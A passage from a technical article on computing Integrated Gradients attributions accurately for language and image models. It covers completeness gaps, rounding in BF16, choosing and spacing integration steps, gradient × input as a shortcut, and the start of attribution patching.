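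The gap should therefore shrink at the integration rule's usual rate. With a left or right Riemann sum, it should eventually halve each time the number of steps doubles. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which adapts IG to follow causal relations among the inputs, found this pattern in a test with 100 synthetic features. A gap that doesn't shrink suggests narrow peaks, rounding errors or a bug, such as dropout left on during the forward passes.

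### Errors that cancel

Suppose that three tokens have one-dimensional embeddings, which all move from 0 to 1, and that the target is

$$F(x)=x_1^2-x_2^2+1.2\,x_3$$

The gradients along the line are 2α, −2α and 1.2. A right Riemann sum with two steps evaluates them at 0.5 and 1:

| Token | Exact score | Two-step score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
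| 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |

The gap is zero even though two of the scores are 50 percent too large and token 1 wrongly ranks above token 3. The three gradients add up to 1.2 at every point on the line, so the gap is zero for any number of steps. Even gradient × input has a gap of zero, with scores of 2, −2 and 1.2.

In general, the gap is at most the sum of the absolute errors in the scores:

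$$G\le\sum_{i=1}^{S}\big|\widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i-\mathrm{IG}_i\big|$$

The completeness gap is a lower bound on the total error, so a large gap proves that the scores are inaccurate, but they can also be inaccurate when the gap is small. Rescaling the scores to the correct total, for example, reduces the gap to zero without correcting their ratios.

Averaging over baselines gives errors more chances to cancel, so Achara and colleagues checked their IG runs separately for each baseline before averaging. A summed target has the same problem, because an overestimate for one output token can cancel an underestimate for another.

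The ranking can also be nearly correct despite a large gap, if the errors change most scores by a similar factor. On four test questions, Achara and colleagues compared attributions computed with different numbers of random samples. With a zero baseline, the median rank correlation between them was 0.98, but the median gap was 0.64 for a target bounded between 0 and 1. The order of the tokens might still have been usable, but the scores would have been badly misleading as measures of how much each token contributed.

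Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-VIEW*, found a milder version of this in a weather-forecasting model. Their maps of IG scores hardly changed beyond four steps, although the gap at four steps sometimes exceeded 5 percent. They made four steps the default in their interactive tool and recommended eight for users with a GPU.

### Small changes in output

The relative gap becomes useless when the input and the baseline give nearly the same output. An absolute gap of 0.01 is 50 percent of the change if a prompt raises a token's log-probability from −2.02 to −2.00, but only 0.1 percent if the prompt raises it from −12 to −2. The change is often small for word endings and common words, because a model can predict them from the preceding output tokens with little help from the prompt.

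The scores can be large even when the output changes little, because positive and negative scores cancel. If the positive scores add up to 5.01 and the negative ones to −4.99, for example, their sum is only 0.02. In *Hypothesis Generation and Semantic Attribution in Inverse Perturbation Modeling*, Passigan and Kellis therefore compare the gap with the sum of the absolute scores. The absolute scores in this example add up to 10, so a gap of 0.01 is 0.1 percent of the total.

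### Probabilities and log-probabilities

Gaps for different targets are not comparable, even for the same prediction. Suppose that a token's log-odds rise evenly along the path from −7 to 2.2, so that its probability rises from 0.0009 to 0.90. A right Riemann sum with ten steps gives:

| Target | True change | Estimate | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.036 | 4.0% |
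| Log-probability | 6.896 | 6.476 | 0.420 | 6.1% |

With the same ten points, the estimate passes the 5 percent test for one target and fails it for the other. The log-probability rises fastest at the baseline, which the right Riemann sum leaves out, so the estimate is too low. The probability is almost flat at the baseline and still rising at the real input, which the sum includes, so the estimate is too high.

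Absolute limits need even more care. Achara and colleagues allowed a median gap of 0.01 and a maximum of 0.05, which is reasonable for a target between 0 and 1. For the summed log-probability of a 100-token answer, which might be −300, the same limits would be extremely strict.

### Rounding

More steps reduce the quadrature error but not the rounding error. Most large language models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps 8 significant binary digits. According to *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026), a single rounding to BF16 can change a number by up to 0.4 percent, compared with about 0.00001 percent in the 32-bit format FP32. FP16, another 16-bit format, is more precise than BF16, but it still rounds 1.00012 to 1 in an example from *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

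In the log-probability example, the quadrature error is 6.1 percent at ten steps and roughly halves each time the number of steps doubles. If rounding adds a constant error of 1 percent, the rounding error exceeds the quadrature error after about 60 steps, and extra steps then barely improve the result.

*Induced Numerical Instability* (2026) gives a bound that separates two sources of rounding error. Let ε be the largest relative error of one rounding, and L the largest factor by which a function f can magnify a change in its input. The error in the computed value of f(x) is then at most about

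$$L\,\varepsilon\,\|x\|+\varepsilon\,\|f(x)\|$$

The first term comes from rounding the input and the second from rounding the result.

Rounding the result can make the reference value for the gap very inaccurate. Between 256 and 512, BF16 can represent only even whole numbers, so a summed log-probability of −300.7 becomes −300. If the prompt changes the sum by only 3, this rounding causes a 23 percent error. Software can prevent it by computing the softmax, the logarithms and their sum in 32 bits, but this doesn't restore precision already lost when the model produces its logits in BF16, where a logit of 20 can be off by 0.06.

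Accumulating the gradients in 32 bits also helps. If a program adds gradients one at a time to a BF16 total, the total eventually stops growing, because BF16 rounds 256 + 1 back to 256. With 1,000 equal gradients, the total stops at about a quarter of the correct value. A 32-bit total for the example prompt takes only 16 MB. Captum sums over the steps in 32 bits because it converts the step weights to 32 bits before multiplying the gradients by them.

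The final sum, over millions of coordinates with mixed signs, can use 64-bit arithmetic with negligible overhead. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026) shows the benefit in a problem that required distinguishing very small differences from zero. On random matrices for which the true difference was zero, the computed difference reached 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ in 32 bits but always stayed below 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ in 64 bits.

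None of this corrects errors that arise inside the forward and backward passes, where each layer can magnify the rounding errors of the layers before it. *More Bits Won't Fix It* compared BF16 and FP32 gradients in Gemma 4 models on prompts with medical images. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the cosine similarity between the two gradients was at least 0.98 in blocks 4 to 6 but only 0.02 and 0.01 in the two lowest blocks, where their directions were practically unrelated. Qwen3.8-27B did better on the same prompts, with similarities of 0.67 to 0.93. Gradients were less fragile on long text prompts than on images, but BF16 still spoiled them.

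This is a problem for IG on input embeddings, which uses the gradient at the bottom of the network. Averaging over many steps can reduce errors that vary randomly from one step to the next, but not errors that all steps share. The remedy is to run the passes themselves in FP32, which doubles the memory for the weights, to 32 GB in the 8-billion-parameter example. Before switching, a user can compute the gradient at one or two points in both formats and compare the results.

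The number format doesn't fully determine the error. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) notes that a program can store numbers in BF16 and still compute some intermediate results more precisely, so two programs running the same model can produce different probabilities. The endpoint values should therefore come from the same code as the steps. If a fast text-generation program supplies F(x) instead, the gap also includes the difference between the two programs' outputs.

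A number format's range matters as well as its precision. One of the attribution runs by Achara and colleagues on Llama-2 7B produced infinite or undefined values in FP16 but finite values in BF16, which is less precise but has a much wider range.

### Comparing scores at Q and 2Q points

To find errors that cancel in the total, a user can compute the scores twice, with Q points and with 2Q points, and compare them one by one. Passigan and Kellis accept a result only if

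$$\|V_{2Q}-V_Q\|_1\le 10^{-5}+10^{-3}\,\|V_{2Q}\|_1$$

Here V is the list of scores, and the double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute values. The scores may change by at most 0.1 percent of their combined size in total, plus a tiny allowance that matters only when all of them are close to zero. Passigan and Kellis also require the completeness gap to be small relative to the absolute scores. They start with 16 and 32 Gauss–Legendre points, go on to 64 and 128 if necessary, and abandon the calculation if it still fails at 128.

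The three-token example correctly fails this test. Going from two steps of the right rule to four changes the scores from 1.5, −1.5 and 1.2 to 1.25, −1.25 and 1.2, a total change of 0.5, which is above the limit of 0.0037. The right rule doesn't pass until Q reaches 312, while Gauss–Legendre quadrature gives the exact scores from the start because the gradients vary linearly along the path.

Comparing 16 with 32 Gauss–Legendre points takes 48 gradients, and continuing to double up to 128 points takes 240 in total. A right Riemann sum can reuse its points when their number doubles, so the comparison needs only the larger run's gradients.

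Comparing runs with different step counts can't replace checking the completeness gap, because both runs may miss the same peak in the gradient. For the steep sigmoid centred on 0.15, whose output changes by almost 1, a right Riemann sum gives 0.0018 with both five and ten steps. The runs agree, but the gap is 99.8 percent of that change. Both checks can miss an error if a peak lies between all the sampled points and its effects on different tokens cancel.

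A tolerance of 0.1 percent is stricter than many uses require. Achara and colleagues allowed differences of up to 10 percent between score vectors, measured by Euclidean distance, and also required a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. Someone who only wants the ten most important tokens may just need both runs to select the same ten. Correlation alone, which Lucatelli and colleagues used to compare their maps, is a weaker test of the values, because it would still be 1 if doubling the steps doubled every score.

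### Accurate scores for the wrong comparison

A program could achieve a completeness gap of zero without computing any gradients, by assigning the entire change in output to the first token and zero to every other token. Even when IG computes every integral accurately, the scores account only for the difference in output between the chosen input and baseline, along the chosen path.

Achara and colleagues ran into this problem with pairs of medical questions that differed only in whether they included a decisive test result. To explain how the result changed the model's uncertainty, they used the question without it as the baseline. The two prompts had different lengths, so the researchers had to move, repeat or drop some tokens to line up the embeddings, and keep the longer prompt's position settings. In one pair, adding the test result reduced the uncertainty measure by 0.479 when the model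 processed both prompts normally, but increased it by 0.003 when measured from the altered baseline. IG's attributions summed to within 0.00001 of this increase. Across all four pairs, the alteration shifted the measured change in uncertainty by 0.20 to 0.54.

The gap can't reveal such a mistake, because its reference value comes from the same altered baseline, but one more forward pass on the baseline prompt in its normal form does. This check also applies to any text baseline that the user has padded or cut to length.

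The path needs a separate justification. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which discusses IG for comparing banks' financial forecasts, recommends monitoring the gap but warns that points between two real inputs may be meaningless. For instance, two forecasts may cover different loans, and there is no sensible halfway point between two loan files.

Numerically accurate scores may also disagree with the effects of deletion. Passigan and Kellis applied an IG-based method to the messages passed between genes in their network. In their worked examples, the totals were correct to within 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. They then deleted messages one at a time and compared the effects with the scores. Across nine cell lines, the average rank correlation was 0.86 for the first round of messages and 0.43 for the fourth and last. For their main example, a gene called TTK, the last-round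 correlation was negative in both models they tested. This doesn't show that the scores are wrong, because deleting one message is a different intervention from moving all the inputs together, but a user who wants to know the effect of a deletion should test it directly.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that methods satisfying completeness and linearity, including IG, can be wrong about how a model would respond to changed inputs, with significant probability and even for very simple models. The proof assumes completeness, so it applies even to IG scores with no completeness gap.

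## How many steps are needed and where to put them

Most users take the number of steps from earlier work. Sundararajan and colleagues based their range of 20 to 300 steps on 2017 networks, such as an image classifier and a small model that sorted questions by type. For English–German translation they used an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, and said it needed 100 to 1,000 steps because it was highly nonlinear. Captum defaults to 50 steps for every kind of network.

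Later tests on image classifiers often used 300 steps, the upper end of the 2017 range, as the reference for accuracy. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) compared scores for AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, with 300-step scores and chose 128 steps. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which scores visual concepts inside a network, found that using 20 steps gave almost the same ranking of concepts as using 300, with a rank correlation above 0.998. Neither comparison can detect an error that remains at 300 steps.

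### A step test on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters

*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* tested nine step counts of up to 1,500 on 100 questions from each of three reasoning datasets, using the embedding of the end-of-sequence token as the baseline. The researchers chose 500 steps for Falcon3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and 1,000 for Qwen2.5-7B.

These counts are 10 and 20 times Captum's default. For the 8-billion-parameter example, on one A100 at 50 percent utilisation, they mean:

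| Steps | FLOPs, summed target | Time, summed target | Time, full table with separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 11 seconds | 18 minutes |
| 500 | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 1.9 minutes | 3 hours |
| 1,000 | 3.5 × 10¹⁶ | 3.8 minutes | 6 hours |

At 500 steps, IG no longer takes less compute than ablation for this 1,000-token prompt. Removing the tokens one at a time also takes 1.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, or about half that with a cache.

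The researchers may not have needed so many steps for their own purpose. They asked a model to explain its answer, told it which five input words had the highest scores, and asked it to revise the explanation. Those five words accounted for 70 to 80 percent of the total absolute score, so moderate errors would probably have left most of the list unchanged. When they picked the words by attention weights instead, which requires no gradients, the revised explanations were about equally faithful. After two revisions, 36.8 percent were unfaithful with IG and 36.6 percent with attention. The step test measured only the gap, so it does not show whether 50 or 100 steps would have selected the same words.

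### Finding the most important tokens

If a user only wants to know which tokens matter most, extra steps often make little difference. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) compared 50 with 250 steps on a BERT model that classified film reviews by sentiment. The completeness gap fell from 0.304 to 0.055. Comprehensiveness, which measures how far the prediction drops when the top 20 percent of tokens are masked, rose only from 0.345 to 0.352. Sufficiency, which measures how far it drops when only the top tokens are kept, got slightly worse.

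In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) found the same on a RoBERTa model that rates how strongly a text expresses goal-directed behaviour. They tried 50, 100, 300, 700 and 1,000 steps. The gap levelled off at around 300, but the comprehensiveness and sufficiency curves were almost identical from 50 steps upwards. They chose 300 steps, which takes six times as many gradients as 50.

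Their results also show that a baseline with a small relative gap can still be a poor choice. Of the four baselines they tried, mask embeddings gave the smallest gap but the worst comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Enguehard found that mask embeddings gave IG much better results than padding on three other models, so the best baseline seems to depend on the model.

In two studies of the image classifier InceptionV3, the pixel ranking was nearly as useful with 32 steps as with 128, but the pixel scores were much less accurate. Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, measured the insertion score, which is high if restoring the top-ranked pixels first quickly brings back the correct prediction. It was 0.129 with 32 steps and 0.135 with 128. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* reports that the average relative gap between the sum of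 the pixel scores and the correct total fell from 37 percent to 7 percent over the same range.

This is possible because such tests depend only on the order of the scores. Achara and colleagues used other medical questions as baselines. Increasing the number of samples barely changed the token ranking, with a median correlation of 0.995, but the score vectors still differed by 16 percent.

Using too few steps can make IG less effective. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) presents a detector for text altered to fool a classifier, and tests IG as a way to find the important words. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 100 raised the detector's F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, from 0.803 to 0.839, with most of the gain between 25 and 50 steps. The time per text rose only about sevenfold, from 0.043 to 0.296 seconds, presumably because part of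 the work does not depend on the step count.

A user can check a ranking by comparing the differences between scores with the likely error in each score. If two tokens score 0.50 and 0.48, errors of up to 0.05 could reverse their order, but a third token with a score of 0.90 would still rank above both.

### Averages over many inputs

With averaging, very few steps can be enough. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for fictional characters with hidden preferences, then asked it to report those preferences. Only some versions of the model reported accurately, and the researchers wanted to know whether those versions used the same internal parts for choosing and reporting.

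They computed IG scores for the outputs of a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added in fine-tuning, once for each task, and measured the cosine similarity between the two sets of scores. It was higher in the accurate models. The difference between the two groups depended on the number of steps as follows:

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in similarity | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

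The main analysis used seven steps, and the conclusion was the same with four or more. But the value may not have converged, because it was still falling slightly at seven, the largest number tested.

Four steps would be risky for explaining a single prompt. Atkinson and colleagues averaged the scores over 50 inputs for each task and then compared 32 pairs of models. They also departed from the usual path by leaving the input embeddings unchanged and scaling the adapter's outputs from zero to full strength, so the model processed real text at every step.

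One study that scored the parts of an adapter used the midpoint rule, with so few steps that the choice of rule mattered. The target was the divergence between the predictions of the scaled model and those of the full model. At full strength the two models are identical and the divergence is at its minimum, so every gradient is zero. A one-step right Riemann sum uses only that point, so it would have given every part of the adapter a score of zero.

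Averaging removes errors that differ in sign from one input to the next, such as those from narrow peaks that fall in different places relative to the steps. It does not remove errors that all inputs share. For a smooth integrand f, a right Riemann sum is off by approximately

$$\frac{f(1)-f(0)}{2n}$$

If the gradient is usually larger at the baseline than at the real input, this error is negative for most prompts, so averaging over a thousand prompts does not remove it. More steps or a better quadrature rule would reduce it.

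### Reading the values

Some uses depend on the size of the scores. If the log-probability total is 3, a 5 percent error means a 20-fold rise in probability could appear as anything from 17-fold to 23-fold, which is good enough for most purposes. But anyone claiming that one sentence contributed twice as much as another has to check the individual scores, and may well need the 500 or 1,000 steps that the test on 7- to 8-billion-parameter models suggested.

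### One path per word

Enguehard's own method, Sequential IG, moves one word at a time from a mask embedding to its real value and keeps the other words fixed, so a text of N words needs N separate paths. Film reviews in the test averaged about 25 words, so Sequential IG with 10 steps per path needed about as many gradients as ordinary IG with 250 steps. Sequential IG scored higher on comprehensiveness, at 0.373 against 0.352.

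The amount of computation grows quickly with input length. On one T4 GPU, Enguehard needed about an hour per model for each dataset of short reviews, but around five days for 2,000 longer reviews with BERT or RoBERTa. A 1,000-token prompt at 10 steps per token would take 10,000 gradients, 200 times as many as a 50-step run.

Most of this work is unnecessary if the user wants only one score per word. By completeness, the coordinates of word i's embedding have scores that add up to

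$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij}=F(x)-F(\bar{x}^{\,i})$$

where $\bar{x}^{\,i}$ is the text with word i masked. Enguehard states this property and then adds up the coordinates in exactly this way before rescaling the scores. The right-hand side is simply the effect of masking the word, so ablation gives the same result without numerical error. It takes one forward pass per word, about a twentieth of the arithmetic of ten IG steps.

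The comparison with ordinary IG is therefore a comparison between IG and ablation. Comprehensiveness also measures the effect of masking words, so ablation's good result is unsurprising. Aghababaei and colleagues found an improvement only in comprehensiveness and only for texts of up to about 10 tokens. However, they used a zero baseline and gave Sequential IG fewer steps than IG on three of their four datasets. On the shortest texts, Sequential IG took 4.66 seconds per text, compared with 0.45 for IG.

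### More steps where the output changes

A user can move steps to where they are most useful on the path instead of adding more. Bhat and Raychowdhury (2023), in *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI*, noticed that InceptionV3 recognised an image early on the path from black. In their example, the probability of the correct label was 0.83 at α = 0.25 and 0.89 at the real image, so evenly spaced steps would use three quarters of the computation on the last 0.06 increase.

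Their method works as follows:

1. Divide the path into a few equal intervals and run one forward pass at each boundary.
2. Calculate how much the output changes in each interval, ignoring the sign, and take the square root.
3. Share out the n steps in proportion to these square roots.
4. Run ordinary IG within each interval and add the results.

The square root is a compromise. When they shared out the steps in proportion to the change itself, the flat intervals received almost none.

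This reduced the running time on ImageNet photographs by a factor of 2.6 for a completeness gap below 0.02, and 3.6 for a gap below 0.005. The extra forward passes took 0.2 to 3.2 percent of the total time. Dividing the path into more than eight intervals made the results worse, because some intervals again received too few steps. All the step positions are set before the first gradient is computed, so the software can still run the steps in batches.

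The steep sigmoid centred on α = 0.15 shows how the saving arises, because almost all of its change of 1 happens in the first quarter of the path. If 20 steps are divided among four equal intervals, with one step in each of the last three, 17 are left for the first. A right Riemann sum then gives 1.01. Twenty evenly spaced steps give 2.50, because one of them lands on the peak and is given far too much weight. Even spacing would need 68 steps to be equally fine around the peak. The five forward passes at the interval boundaries take as much arithmetic as two and a half steps.

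Uneven spacing can also make the result worse. The gentler sigmoid, with a factor of 20 in the exponent, changes by 0.953. The square-root rule allots 13, 5, 1 and 1 steps to the four quarters, and the right Riemann sum gives 0.916, which is further from the true change than the 0.927 from even spacing. With even spacing, the sum is too high where the integrand rises and too low where it falls, and the two errors partly cancel. The square-root rule puts the steps closer together on the rising side than on part of the falling side, so the errors cancel less.

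The change in output is also an imperfect guide to where the gradients are hard to integrate. If the output rises and falls back within one interval, it is the same at both ends, so the interval gets few steps. This can also happen when two tokens have large effects of opposite sign, because the effects cancel in the output.

### One set of positions for all inputs

*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* describes RiemannOpt, which chooses the step positions once per model. The researchers ran 128 evenly spaced steps on each of 200 images and measured how quickly the gradient changed at each point of the path, averaged over all pixels. They then used an optimiser to find the positions that minimised the error bound for a left Riemann sum, and reused these positions for about 40,000 images.

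This bound also leads to a square root, but of a different quantity. Suppose that the path has equal intervals of length L, that the integrand's average absolute slope in interval i is $D_i$, and that the interval gets $m_i$ steps. The bound is approximately

$$\sum_i \frac{D_i L^2}{2m_i}$$

For a fixed total number of steps, the approximation error is smallest when $m_i$, the number of steps in segment $i$, is proportional to $\sqrt{D_i}$, where $D_i$ measures how much the gradient changes in that segment. Steps should therefore be dense where the gradient changes quickly. Bhat and Raychowdhury instead make them dense where the gradient is large, but a large gradient that stays constant needs only one step.

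The average relative completeness gap on InceptionV3 was:

| Steps | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 70.8% | 37.4% | 16.6% | 6.6% |
| RiemannOpt | 40.4% | 22.3% | 12.3% | 6.5% |

RiemannOpt with 16 steps was nearly as accurate as even spacing with 32. Its advantage shrank as the number of steps grew and had almost disappeared at 128, where both methods' errors still exceeded the usual limit of 5 percent. The paper's claim of a fourfold saving comes from Blur IG, a variant whose path starts from a blurred image. For ordinary IG, RiemannOpt mainly improves results that are still inaccurate.

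Choosing the positions took 200 × 128, or 25,600, gradients. For the 8-billion-parameter model with 1,000-token prompts, that would take about an hour and a half on an A100 at 50 percent utilisation. This adds little to the total time needed to explain thousands of prompts, but a lot if there are only ten.

### Uneven spacing for text

Both methods were developed and tested on images, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test on a text generator. RiemannOpt worked because the gradients changed fastest at about the same place, near α = 0.1, for every image its developers inspected. They suggest this comes from training on images of varying brightness. Makino and colleagues found that the peaks in BERT and RoBERTa moved from text to text, which would favour looking for them separately in each prompt, as Bhat and Raychowdhury do for each image.

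With a zero baseline, the same step positions may work for every prompt, because normalisation can produce a peak in the gradient next to the baseline whatever the prompt. Liu and colleagues used 20 steps for LLaMA-3.2, so each gradient represented 5 percent of the path. If the large gradients they saw near the baseline occupy a much shorter stretch, their sums gave those gradients too much weight. Several small steps near the baseline would show whether this happened.

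Choosing positions separately for each output token nearly doubles the arithmetic for the 100-token answer, because rows that use different positions can't share their forward passes. Finding the intervals takes no more work for the full table than for one row. A compromise is to add up the absolute changes for all output tokens and use one set of positions for the whole table. This problem does not arise with a summed target.

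### Doubling the steps until the scores settle

Since no fixed number suits every prompt, a user can let the software decide when to stop. With a right Riemann sum, the procedure is:

1. Compute the scores with a small number of steps, such as 16.
2. Evaluate the gradient halfway between neighbouring points, including halfway between the baseline and the first point.
3. Average the old scores with the scores from the new points. The result is the right Riemann sum with twice as many steps.
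4. Stop if the completeness gap and the change in the individual scores are both small enough. Otherwise go back to the second step.
5. Give up at a fixed maximum and report that the scores have not converged.

For a smooth integrand, the change between two rounds is a fair estimate of the remaining error, because doubling the steps roughly halves it.

A right Riemann sum that starts with $n_0$ steps and stops at N needs N gradients in total, exactly as many as a single run with N steps. Gauss–Legendre quadrature has to start afresh each time, so its total is

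$$n_0+2n_0+4n_0+\dots+N=2N-n_0$$

Repeatedly doubling the number of steps from 16 to 512 takes a total of 512 gradients with the right rule and 1,008 with Gauss–Legendre, or 1.9 and 3.8 minutes in the example with a summed target. If Gauss–Legendre stops one doubling earlier, at 256 steps, it takes 496 gradients, slightly fewer than the right rule takes to reach 512 steps.

Other rules can also reuse their points. The trapezoid rule needs one extra gradient, at the baseline. The midpoint rule can't reuse anything when the number of steps doubles, but it can when the number triples, because the middle of each old interval is also the middle of one of its thirds. Clenshaw–Curtis quadrature, another textbook rule, places its points at

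$$\alpha_k=\frac{1-\cos(k\pi/N)}{2},\qquad k=0,1,\dots,N$$

Clenshaw–Curtis points cluster towards both ends of the path, much as Gauss–Legendre points do, and doubling N keeps all the old points. For most smooth functions, the rule is nearly as accurate as Gauss–Legendre. It suits users who expect a peak near the baseline but do not know how many steps they need to resolve it.

Doubling the number of steps wastes computation if the right number is already known. Suppose 100 steps are enough for a prompt. Starting from 16, the first sufficient number is 128, and the software must double again to 256 to confirm that the scores have settled. It computes 256 gradients instead of 100.

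The procedure saves computation when prompts differ widely. In one test by Makino and colleagues, about 60 of 100 texts first came within 5 percent by 100 steps, while others needed up to 1,000. If 60 texts stop at 250 steps and the other 40 go on to 1,000, the total is 55,000 gradients, compared with 100,000 if every text gets 1,000 steps. A user who wants a single step count for a large dataset can run the procedure on 100 prompts and choose the count at which 95 have settled.

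The same idea works within a single explanation. In the full table for a 100-token answer, 80 rows might settle at 128 steps and 20 at 1,024. If the software stops running backward passes for rows that have settled and still shares the forward passes, the total arithmetic is about 31 percent of what 1,024 steps for every row would require. A similar saving is possible when averaging over baselines. Achara and colleagues compared one question with 128 others and refined only five of the 128 integrals. If those five need four times as many steps as the rest, refining them adds about 12 percent to the computation, while refining all 128 would quadruple it.

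The completeness gap can't serve as a stopping test for variants of IG that force the sum to be correct. One such variant, Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI), measures how much the output changes at each step and divides that change among the inputs in proportion to their squared gradients. The attributions therefore add up to the exact change in output for any number of steps, but the number of steps still matters a great deal. In Singhi and Kumari's InceptionV3 tests, the insertion score for IDGI more than doubled between 8 and 128 steps, rising by 0.224 to 0.419, while the score for ordinary IG rose by only 0.024.

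*IG-Lens* applies the same principle to whole layers and notes that the number of steps no longer affects the accuracy of the total. With a single score per layer, the observed changes add up to the difference between the outputs at the two ends, so one step gives the same result as a hundred. When a method divides that difference among many tokens, only comparing the individual scores can show whether it has used enough steps.

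## Cheaper methods that need one or two passes

One gradient of the summed target takes 3.5 × 10¹³ FLOPs in the 8-billion-parameter example, or about 0.2 seconds on an A100 at 50 percent utilisation. Fifty steps of IG take 11 seconds, and 500 take nearly two minutes. Several methods compute only one gradient or replace it with a single modified backward pass.

### The error of gradient × input

Gradient × input is IG with a single step at the real input. It also follows from a Taylor expansion, which shows what it leaves out. Let Δ = x − x′ be the difference between the input and the baseline, and let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the target at the real input. To second order,

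$$F(x)-F(x')\approx\sum_{i=1}^{S}\Delta_i^{\top}\nabla_{x_i}F(x)-\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H\Delta$$

The terms of the sum are the gradient × input scores, and the last term is the error in their total. Expanding the gradient along the path in the same way gives the error for a single token:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i\approx\Delta_i^{\top}\nabla_{x_i}F(x)-\tfrac12\,\Delta_i^{\top}\sum_{j=1}^{S}H_{ij}\Delta_j$$

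The error is large if the baseline is far away, if the target curves sharply, or if a token's effect depends on other tokens. Suppose a prompt states a fact twice and either statement is enough. A simple model is F = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂), where both inputs go from 0 to 1. Both slopes are zero at the real input, so gradient × input gives 0 and 0, while IG gives ½ and ½. If both statements are necessary, so that F = x₁x₂, gradient × input gives 1 and 1, which add up to twice the correct total, and IG again gives ½ and ½. In both cases gradient × input agrees exactly with ablation, because the function is linear in each input separately.

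The second-order term is a poor warning sign when the target has saturated. For the sigmoid that rises by 0.9933, gradient × input gives 0.0007, and adding the second-order correction raises this only to 0.0058 because the curvature at the real input is also almost zero.

Pramanik and colleagues' method, HETA, adds second-order information to its scores. On 1,000 examples of 1,024 tokens with Phi-3 14B, the full version took 520 seconds and 47 GB. A low-rank approximation took 375 seconds and 39 GB, and its score on a deletion test fell only from 0.60 to 0.58. Second derivatives help capture how tokens interact when the inputs are close to the real one. If the function is flat there, an additional ordinary gradient halfway along the path is likely to reveal more.

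### When one gradient is enough

For some networks the shortcut has no error at all. Suppose that multiplying the input by any positive number α multiplies the output by the same number:

$$F(\alpha x)=\alpha F(x)$$

Differentiating both sides of F(αx) = αF(x) with respect to x gives α∇F(αx) = α∇F(x), so the gradient at αx equals the gradient at x. The gradient is therefore constant along the path from a zero baseline, and its average over the path equals the gradient at the real input. This makes gradient × input equal to IG, and its scores add up to F(x) because F(0) = 0.

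Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth prove a more general result in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*. If F(αx) = αᵏF(x) for some k of at least 1, the gradient at αx is αᵏ⁻¹ times the gradient at x. The average of αᵏ⁻¹ between 0 and 1 is 1/k, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=\frac1k\,x_i^{\top}\nabla_{x_i}F(x)$$

The shortcut is k times too large, but the ranking is correct. The product x₁x₂ is a case with k = 2.

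A ReLU network satisfies the condition with k = 1 if its layers have no biases, the constants that a layer adds to its output. Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers with and without biases and compared gradient × input with numerically computed IG:

| Network | Top-5 accuracy, with → without biases | Difference from IG, with → without biases |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.2% → 78.5% | 79.0% → 1.2% |
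| VGG16 | 90.4% → 90.3% | 97.8% → 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.6% → 91.1% | 93.8% → 0.0% |

Removing the biases reduced accuracy slightly and made the shortcut's results nearly identical to those of IG. In ordinary classifiers, which have biases, the two differed by 79 to 98 percent on average, so the shortcut was a bad estimate of IG.

### What breaks the condition in a transformer

Many language models have few or no biases, but other parts of a transformer respond to scaling in incompatible ways:

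| Part | Effect of multiplying its input by α |
|---|---|
| Linear layer without a bias | Output is multiplied by α |
| RMSNorm, ignoring ε | Output stays the same |
| Comparison of queries with keys | Scores are multiplied by α² |
| Softmax | Weights become more even or more concentrated |
| SiLU, a smooth alternative to ReLU | Output is about half the input near zero and nearly equal to it for large positive inputs |

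Skip connections then add results that scale differently, and the final softmax breaks the condition once more if the target is a log-probability.

RMSNorm causes a problem for gradient × input with a zero baseline. The dot product of an embedding with its gradient measures how the target responds to a change in the embedding's length. RMSNorm removes this change before the first attention layer, so only the copy in the skip connection carries it forward. The score therefore omits nearly all of the token's effect through the first attention layer. In a model that normalised its embeddings before any other step, every score would be close to zero, however important the token.

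This follows from the architecture, but its practical effect has to be measured for each model. IG can recover the missing part only from steps close to the baseline. Using another token's embedding as the baseline reduces the problem for both methods, because the path then changes the embedding's direction as well as its length.

### Attribution patching

Research on circuits, the parts of a model that carry out a particular task, often uses the same first-order approximation. Activation patching tests a part directly by running the model on a clean prompt, such as "The keys on the cabinet", with one internal activation replaced by its value from a corrupted prompt, such as "The key on the cabinet". If the model becomes less likely to continue with "are", the activation matters. Each test needs its own forward pass, and even GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, has 32,491 connections between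 its attention heads and MLPs to test.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects at once. For a connection from component u to component v, with clean activation $z_u$ and corrupted activation $z'_u$, the estimated change in a loss L is

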